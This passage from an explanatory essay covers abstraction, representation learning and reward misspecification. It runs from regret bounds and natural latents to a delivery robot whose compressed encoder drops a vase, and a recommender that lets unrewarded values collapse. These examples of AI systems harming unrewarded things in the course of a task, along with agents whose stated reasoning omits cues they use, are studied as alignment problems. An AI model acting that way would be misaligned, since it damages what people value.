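Now suppose the robot's memory merges the two histories, so the robot must bet "yes" with the same probability q after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the left-pointing sign and q after the right-pointing one. These add up to 1, so averaged over the two histories, it is wrong half the time, whatever q is. Its average regret is at least c(γ)/2.

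An evaluation draws many pairs of histories and many bets. The aliased mass is the share of these draws in which the agent has merged the two histories although they call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Nayebi's bound is

average regret ≥ aliased mass × c(γ)/2

With γ = 0.25, c(γ) is 1/1.5, or about 0.667, so an aliased mass of 0.1 gives an average regret of at least 0.1 × 0.667/2 = 0.033. In the fork example, a robot that forgets the sign wins half its bets instead of three quarters. This is a relative loss of one third, and it happens in a tenth of the draws, so the average regret is again 0.033. Conversely, if an agent's average regret is 0.01, its aliased mass at this margin is at most 0.03.

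Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this bound requires only low average regret, and it covers agents that randomise and can't see the full state. However, it doesn't require an agent to keep every distinction between predictive states. Two histories that give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 have different predictive states but call for the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not, in general, reveal the probabilities behind the bets.

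More demanding bets can reveal the probabilities an agent assigns to events. Suppose the agent can bet either on an event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% one, it must put the event's probability between those figures. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, this bound is 0.0025, so the typical error is at most 0.05.

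### When two agents must agree

Nayebi also proves that two agents will merge exactly the same histories under certain conditions. For each history, sort the bets into confident yes (a probability of at least ½ + γ), confident no (at most ½ − γ) and neither. The conditions are:

- Both agents face the same histories and bets, and the average regret of both approaches zero.
- Both memories are minimal, meaning that they merge any two histories whose bets all fall into the same classes.
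- Whenever two histories differ in these classes, the evaluation has some chance of including a bet on which they call for opposite confident answers.

Both memories then divide the histories that the evaluation covers into the same groups. The labels may differ, but each agent's memory state determines the other's.

Much of this agreement comes from the conditions. An agent can have low regret without a minimal memory, just as a network can earn high reward without dropping wall colour. The last condition also excludes some ordinary cases. If two histories differ only in that an event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.5 after the other, they belong to different classes, but no bet has opposite confident answers after the two histories.

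The condition that agents face the same bets matters most. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never test. A robot that never has to bet on the colour of its next image can merge red walls with blue ones and have no regret. The histories worth separating here depend on what the evaluation tests, whereas for limited controllers they depended on what the controller could do.

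Nayebi suggests that shared demands of this kind could explain why networks trained on increasingly general tasks come to resemble one another and, in some respects, brains. This is plausible where the tasks overlap, but it gives no reason to expect machines to agree with people about things that matter to people and never come up in the machines' training.

### How many bits an optimal policy carries

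An agent with a single reward needs to know much less than an agent that can be given any goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If the observer learns which policy is optimal, they gain exactly

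n × log₂ m bits

about the environment.

The proof relies on symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action in each state. If one of them is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of some actions in some states gives an equally likely environment in which a different policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in the same share of environments, 1/mⁿ, and learning which one is optimal gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed period or a long-run average.

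In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used, an optimal policy carries about 46 bits. There are 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits leave most of the environment undetermined. They are just enough to specify the best action in each state, so the coarsest rung of the ladder, which has at most five groups here, loses none of this information as long as the agent knows the best action for each group.

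An agent with a different reward would also carry 46 bits, but those bits could be about other features of the environment, so the matching count is not a reason to expect the two agents to share abstractions.

The starting assumption also describes worlds with almost no regularity. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, two states practically never behave alike, so bisimulation has nothing to merge. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting beliefs that treat the actions symmetrically, but those beliefs may not fit a building with many similar corridors either.

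### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In the arguments from competence, whether agents share distinctions depends on whether they share tests. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the researcher John Wentworth, attributes shared distinctions more to the world itself. According to the hypothesis, some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will come to use them, and many human concepts are among these summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates this claim about minds from a mathematical claim that describes natural abstractions as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly.

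Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed container. Its particles collide chaotically, so small uncertainties about their positions soon grow large. *The Plan* argues that after a short time, the energy, the number of particles and the volume summarise everything anyone can use to predict the gas. The same would be true for an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a property of the gas.

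Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into a definition and a theorem. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent is natural for two parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from either part alone.

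With only two parts, redundancy is the same as being able to recover the latent when either part is missing.

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times, and the two parts are the first and second thousand flips. If you don't know the coin's bias, seeing 900 heads in the first half leads you to expect about 900 in the second. If you already know that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, you learn nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. You can also estimate the bias from either half, usually to within three percentage points, so it roughly satisfies redundancy.

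The bias satisfies redundancy only roughly because neither half of the flips reveals it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but weakens mediation. For example, if you know only that the bias is between 85% and 95%, the first half still helps you predict the second. The division into two large halves also matters, because if each flip were a separate part, no part would reveal much about the bias.

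### The translation theorem

Two agents, Alice and Bob, explain the same observations with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The exact version has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so anything calculated from the first part is independent of anything calculated from the second. Alice's latent can be calculated from either part, with the same result. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

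Wentworth and Lorell then ask when Alice can be certain in advance that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to all the observations in question.
- They divide those observations into the same two parts.
- Both of their latents satisfy mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The theorem just proved shows that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob could use the entire first part as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who already knows the first part learns nothing more about it from the second. Bob could also use the second part, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

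The theorem also holds approximately, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a similar coin. They ask whether the bias determines the median of the first thousand flips, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen only the second thousand flips has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that median. This uncertainty is small because the two halves are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about three percentage points of one half. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the chance that it falls in that range is about 6%. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

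The median is not a natural latent. You can recover it fairly reliably from either half, but the halves are not independent given the median. Biases of 60% and 90% nearly always give the same median, so even when you know it, the first half still helps you tell the two biases apart and predict the second half.

Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of reports are possible, so any variable that can be determined exactly from either sensor alone must have the same value in all four. A constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts share some value with certainty and are otherwise independent.

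### Natural latents and rewards

Natural latents can differ sharply from the distinctions that a reward requires. Suppose the walls of the robot's corridor have the same colour throughout a run, and two camera images from different places share nothing else. Wall colour is a natural latent of the two images, but all four rungs of the ladder drop it.

The random lamp that sets the reward gives the opposite result. Its colour in one image is unrelated to its colour in the next, so no natural latent of the two images can include it. But if the lamp also lights the floor, and we divide a single image into the lamp and the floor, the colour can be a natural latent of those two parts. So which variables are natural depends on how the agents divide up the world, and the theorem assumes that they already agree on this.

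### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost always because the systems are similar. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and no amount of teaching would give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria.

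To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. The player moves a cursor and can switch the pixel under it between black and white. One program scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white pixel on the rim and each black pixel in the inner four-by-four square. Both programs get the same grid and must be short, so they can't store a separate rule for every pixel. The first should learn to distinguish top from bottom, and the second rim from centre.

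Knowing a pixel's group in one of these partitions gives no information about its group in the other, because half of the 20 rim pixels and half of the 16 central pixels are in the top half of the grid. The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems share abstractions.

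Wentworth replied in the comments that the systems do need similar surroundings, but that sufficiently capable systems can overcome differences in their senses. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they developed a useful concept of it. Wentworth also accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided the goals require general abilities and the systems have them. A narrow or weak system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but the hypothesis still predicts that these come from a discrete set instead of varying continuously from one system to another.

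Wentworth argued that an agent must use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. It could simulate every particle without abstractions and still be correct, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Using a poor abstraction would take little computation but give wrong predictions.

Another commenter imagined both pixel programs on the same board. Each would then have to predict what the other will do, so the first would have a reason to learn about the rim and the centre. Agents that live among people likewise have a good reason to learn human distinctions. But they would be learning a fact about the agents around them, and agents elsewhere would have no reason to learn it.

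The pixel game is too narrow to refute the hypothesis as Wentworth defends it. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone can always explain a failure to converge as a lack of general ability. According to the essay, Alex Altair, one of the researchers behind the count of bits, has suggested that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, with only extremely different goals changing them a lot. This could make the hypothesis more precise, but testing it would require a way to measure differences between goals and between sets of abstractions.

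The gas supports Wentworth's argument better than everyday objects do, though even there the best summary depends a little on the observer. An observer who could measure every particle perfectly would not need to rely on energy and volume. But because the motion is chaotic, the precision required rises very quickly with how far ahead the observer wants to predict, so the same few numbers remain the best summary for a huge range of realistic observers. Nobody has shown that the concepts of a cup or a favour are the best summary for a similarly wide range of observers.

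There is a similar dispute about trained networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which large networks trained for different purposes on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that the networks are converging, but not that this shows they are converging on a model of reality. It argues that the measurements only compare which inputs the networks treat as similar, and that the networks could be converging on what tends to occur together in their data. On this view, categories are useful compressions, and networks trained on human photographs and text would share many of them whether or not the world determines them.

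### What the theorems leave open about human concepts

Like a linear probe, these theorems show only that certain information is present. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could work out the ramp's probability from the robot's choices even if no part of the robot's memory corresponded to the ramp. In the translation theorem, Bob might remember all the first thousand flips without ever calculating the bias. The bias would still be a function of what he remembers, but it would be odd to say he had the concept.

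To apply the convergence result to people, someone would have to specify the tests people face in life and show that people's memories are minimal for those tests. The maze experiments suggest that people's memories are not minimal, since people often noticed irrelevant obstacles near relevant ones. A machine with a minimal memory would drop some of what people keep, even if it passed all the same tests.

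No theorem shows that ordinary words refer to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the temperature of a gas, the bias of a die, and the slowly changing part of a system whose other parts change fast. To show that "cup" belongs with these, someone would have to identify parts of the world that each reveal whether something is a cup and are unrelated once we know that it is. As more direct evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the likely meanings. This is good evidence that people share a stock of possible concepts. But babies and the adults who teach them also have similar brains, senses and needs, and *Abstractions are not Natural* would explain the shared concepts that way.

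Variation among people is a further difficulty. If the versions of a concept that Marti and colleagues found group things differently, they can't all be exact natural latents for the same parts of a system, because any two such latents determine each other. Either most versions only roughly approximate a natural latent, or people divide the world into different parts, in which case the translation theorem doesn't apply to them.

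## Features people value that the reward leaves out

An agent can achieve its goals without learning distinctions that don't affect them, but people may care about some of those distinctions. A company that rewards its delivery robot only for deliveries probably also wants it to avoid breaking things on the way.

### A vase in the corridor

Suppose someone leaves a light vase in the corridor each morning, in the left or right half with equal probability. The robot then makes one delivery, for a reward of 10. It can drive along either half, and both routes take the same time. If it hits the vase, the vase breaks, but the shards don't slow the robot down.

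Each state can be written as a pair (x, v), where v is the condition of the vase (on the left, on the right or broken) and x is everything else. For any action, the reward and the probability of each next x depend only on the current x. The next v can depend on anything. Two states with the same x are therefore at bisimulation distance zero, whatever the condition of the vase in each.

The proof is by induction on the rounds of the calculation that produces the metric, which starts with every distance at zero. Suppose that after some number of rounds, states that differ only in the vase are still at distance zero. Under every action, (x, v) and (x, w) have the same reward and the same chance of reaching each next x. One distribution over next states can therefore be turned into the other by moving probability only between states with the same x, which are at distance zero. This makes the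 transport distance zero, so the new distance between (x, v) and (x, w) is also zero. The distance is therefore zero in every round and in the limit.

An encoder that follows this metric exactly gives the same output wherever the vase is. Suppose the company later freezes the encoder and adds a penalty of 4 for breakage, and the robot has to calculate the penalty from the encoder's outputs before and after each move. Driving along the left half produces the same outputs whether the vase was on the left, on the right or already broken, so the robot must calculate the same penalty in all three cases.

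A robot that can see the vase drives around it and earns 10 (ignoring the discount). With the frozen encoder, the robot has a 50% chance of breaking the vase whichever half it picks, so the company averages 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. A larger penalty doesn't help the robot find the vase, and if the penalty is above 20, the best policy with this encoder is to make no deliveries.

The company could fix this by retraining the encoder with the penalty included. Driving left would then give a reward of −4 if the vase is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so the distance between those two states would be at least 4.

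### Where the argument stops

The proof fails if the vase has any effect on deliveries. Suppose the vase is next to the desk and its shards jam the wheels for one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving on the side with the vase is then worth 9 instead of 10, so the distance between the state with the vase on the left and the state with it on the right is at least 1. But the encoder would keep the vase only as an obstacle, so it could still merge the vase with a cardboard box that causes the same delay. A later penalty for breaking vases would apply to boxes as well.

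Training on more tasks helps only if one of them involves the vase, which is consistent with the theorems on task breadth. The proof would still hold if the learner trained on deliveries to a thousand addresses, but not if it also had to water the flowers in the vase.

Training an encoder to also reconstruct its camera images encourages it to keep the vase, because leaving the vase out causes errors in the pixels it covers. But a small vase covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little error. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) used probes to test what various encoders had kept. For the positions of small objects, where a perfect score is 1, an encoder trained to reconstruct the screen scored 0.18, an untrained network scored 0.19, and one trained directly on the correct answers scored 0.66. Some newer methods also reconstruct less. *TaskSense* (2026), for example,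 reconstructs only the visual information relevant to the task, which could remove the vase again.

The robot might also start from a model that already distinguishes vases, such as an encoder trained on captioned photographs. If the company freezes that model, it will still distinguish vases when a penalty for breaking them is added later. If delivery training keeps changing the model, the result depends on the training method. A bisimulation loss pulls states at distance zero towards the same point, so it tends to erase the distinction between states that differ only in the vase. Ordinary reward training has no such term and may leave the distinction in place.

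### Missing from the reward or from the representation

In this example, the vase is missing from the representation because it was missing from the reward. The two omissions have different consequences:

| | Representation keeps the vase | Representation drops the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Reward counts breakage | The robot can learn to avoid the vase | The robot can't tell which side to avoid |
| Reward ignores breakage | The robot may break the vase, but a later penalty can prevent this | The robot may break the vase, and a later penalty won't help until the encoder changes |

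*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a reward that includes only some of them. In one example, the person wants a content recommendation system to provide advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and a healthy community. The total benefit is the sum of the four amounts, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100.

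Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement does best by raising both to √50, or about 7.1, and letting the other two fall to 0. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimizes a reward that omits some of the attributes a person values, and it settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could trade a little more of that attribute for something the reward includes. If the minimum is low enough, the person can end up worse off by any amount. This last result assumes that extreme states of the world are either impossible or bad for the person, so that endless gains in one attribute can't make up for losses in another.

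This can happen even if the system represents all four attributes perfectly. Unlike in the vase example, the attributes also trade off against each other. The robot breaks the vase only by accident and gains no reward from it, but the recommendation system earns more reward by letting the community decline.

Adding every missing feature to the reward may be impractical. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such reward will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

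A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that stays at a useful intermediate step forever because it earns a small reward for being there. A more complete representation would not correct this, because the error is in the reward.

If a robot learns its reward from people, a feature missing from its representation can end up missing from the reward too. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a robot may misread human guidance when it lacks the features behind that guidance. For example, if a person steers a robot around a vase on the left side of a corridor and the robot does not represent the vase, it may conclude that the person likes the right side.

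### Whether compression tends to drop valued features

The proof shows that compression guided by reward can drop a feature people value. There is little evidence on whether this tends to happen in trained networks.

In the experiment closest to the vase example, Pendharkar tested a bit that the agent's actions changed but the reward ignored. The reward-grounded encoder dropped it. But networks trained for reward often keep more than they need. AlphaZero's network represented many human chess concepts, though those concepts help a player win, while the vase doesn't affect deliveries.

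*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) separates the value an agent loses because of its encoder from the value it loses through poor choices. Recognition regret is the best value achievable with any encoder minus the best achievable with the agent's encoder. Decision regret is the best value achievable with the agent's encoder minus what the agent actually achieves. In the vase example, the frozen encoder has a recognition regret of 10 − 8 = 2. If the robot also makes poor choices and averages 7, its decision regret is 8 − 7 = 1.

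They tested these measures in small mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door in one of three places. During training, the colour of the key and door always revealed where the door was. In the test, both were grey. To separate the two kinds of regret, the researchers retrained first only the part of the network that chooses actions, then the encoder as well. They scaled the regrets to be at most 1:

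| What the agent saw | Regret in training | Recognition regret in the test | Decision regret in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.002 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Door hidden | 0.070 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The agent that saw everything learned from reward alone, and most of its regret in the test came from its decisions. Its encoder had mainly kept too much, including the colours. This is only weak evidence against a tendency to drop valued features, because colour was a useful clue during training and the vase is not. The agent with the hidden door did lack something it needed, but the researchers had filtered it out. Their experiment changed the images but not the reward. The same method could test the vase directly by training a robot on deliveries, adding a penalty for breakage, and comparing retraining only its decisions with retraining the whole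 network.

Pendharkar's results don't support the general claim that reward-guided compression drops more of what people value than predictive learning does. When the bit was irrelevant to the reward, reconstruction kept it, but plain and action-conditioned JEPA dropped it. Both JEPA versions also dropped the bit when it determined the reward, whereas the reward-grounded encoder kept it.

The Atari study found a more familiar example in Boxing, where the screen shows two boxers, their scores and a clock. It compared three ways of learning without reward. Pixel prediction redraws future frames. CPC learns to tell true future observations from false ones, and ST-DIM does something similar for separate patches of the image. These are the probe scores:

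| Feature | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Player's score | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Player's horizontal position | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Opponent's horizontal position | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Most people watching a boxing match would care more about the boxers than the clock. CPC learned little about where the boxers were, because an encoder can do very well at CPC's task by reading the clock.

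The comparison therefore depends on the feature and on the kind of prediction. An unbroken vase stays where it is, so a predictive encoder might well keep it, as the JEPA encoders in an earlier experiment kept a stationary dot. An encoder would be more likely to drop something valuable that changes unpredictably. Pendharkar proposes testing large pretrained encoders next, which would be more informative about real robots than testing a single bit in a small image.

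### Protecting what the reward leaves out

One way to protect the vase is to have the robot leave everything the reward leaves out as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with this restriction, and a reward that matches the person's values on the attributes it includes, any increase in reward makes the person better off. Nobody has to specify how much the vase is worth, but the robot must be able to detect changes to it, which the frozen encoder can't do.

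*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) describes an encoder that might detect such changes without a reward. It learns distances that can differ by direction, and uses the distance back to estimate how hard a change is to undo. The distance from one list of numbers to another is the sum of the increases, ignoring any decreases. If an intact vase is at (0, 3) and a broken one at (1, 0), the distance from intact to broken is 1 and the distance back is 3. The encoder would have to learn this from recordings that include breakage. A robot that avoided every hard-to-undo change might also fail to hand over parcels, so people would still have to say which changes they mind.

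Another option is to keep updating the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that the reward always include the attributes that currently give the person the most benefit per unit of resource. In their content recommendation example, this benefit is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. Suppose revenue and engagement have risen to 6, while diversity and community health have fallen to about 3.7. The benefit is then 0.083 for each of the first two and 0.134 for each of the others, so the person should switch the reward to diversity and community health. The method guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires that someone notice the decline and that the encoder has not already dropped the neglected attributes.

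#### Teaching the robot which features matter

Bobu and colleagues argue for working on the representation itself. They score a robot's representation by how well a linear map can recover the person's features from it:

alignment = −(total squared error of the best linear map) − λ × (number of features the robot keeps)

Suppose a robot and a vase can each be in two positions, which gives four situations. The vase's position is −1 or +1. If the robot represents only its own position, its best guess for the vase is 0, which is wrong by 1 in every situation. The score is then −4 − λ, where λ is the penalty for each feature represented and reflects how much the designer values a small representation. If the robot represents both positions, the score is −2λ, so including the vase is better only if λ is below 4.

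A review of more than 100 papers found few that measured how well learned representations align with people's. In one, using features that people had taught one at a time gave about a third of the error of using raw observations, but noisy features did no better than raw observations. In another, representations learned with human supervision were usually closer to people's than those learned without it, unless the supervision was too sparse. Neither comparison included an encoder compressed by reward. Generally, better alignment took more human effort.

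Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, tried to reduce that effort with a language model. A person describes the task in words, and GPT-4 classifies each type of object and each colour as relevant or irrelevant. The program then blanks out the irrelevant parts of the image, and the robot learns from demonstrations using what remains.

The simulated tasks involved 29 kinds of object and 81 colours or textures. In nine tasks, the robot had to pick up an object that fitted a description, such as something to drink water out of. In two others it had to rotate an object, and in two more it had to sweep a block without touching an obstacle. With between 10 and 50 demonstrations, robots that used the model's choice of features consistently did better than ones that imitated people from the full image. The model's choices worked about as well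 as those of 18 volunteers, who took significantly longer when they had to list the features themselves. From one demonstration of each task, a real robot also learned to bring fruit and to throw away a drink. Most of its failures happened because software described the objects wrongly.

In the sweeping tasks, the instruction named the obstacle. An instruction to deliver a parcel would not mention the vase, and a language model asked only what is relevant to the delivery could reasonably leave it out. The program would then blank the vase out of the image. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but they could answer the same question more accurately and still omit the vase. Language models can also misjudge what they need for the task itself. The household agents, for example, rarely mentioned the progress markers they depended on in their written reasoning.

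People make similar omissions, like the police officers who missed a gun on the dashboard. Peng and colleagues let people correct the model's list, which took less time than writing one from scratch, but a person thinking about the delivery may not add the vase either. It might help to ask what the robot must not damage as well as what the task requires. Another of their versions gave the robot both the original image and the reduced one. It also did better than standard imitation when colours changed or extra objects appeared, and it keeps the vase in the robot's input in case it is needed later.

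#### Keeping a broad set of human distinctions

If nobody can list every valued feature in advance, the robot could start with a representation that resembles people's and learn what they value from feedback. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions that people had rated for morality. Each agent learned from feedback on half of the actions, then chose among the other half without further feedback. The agents differed in which actions they treated as similar, because their similarities came from a range of language models.

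This could help because an agent predicts the rating of a new action from similar ones. Suppose people rate driving over a plate at 10 out of 100 and driving over a leaf at 90. To predict the rating for driving over a vase, an agent might give the plate a weight of 0.9 and the leaf a weight of 0.1, which yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. An agent that treats all three objects alike will predict 50.

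Agents whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on new actions. The pattern held for most of the ten qualities people rated, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty varies too much from person to person. When the reward was the length of the description, human-like similarities were not the best choice.

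These correlations could partly reflect other differences between the language models. But in a simulation that changed only the similarities, agents performed worse as the similarities became less accurate. Below a certain accuracy, they did worse than an agent that learned about each action separately. All the human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so we can't tell from them whether one representation would work for people who value different things.
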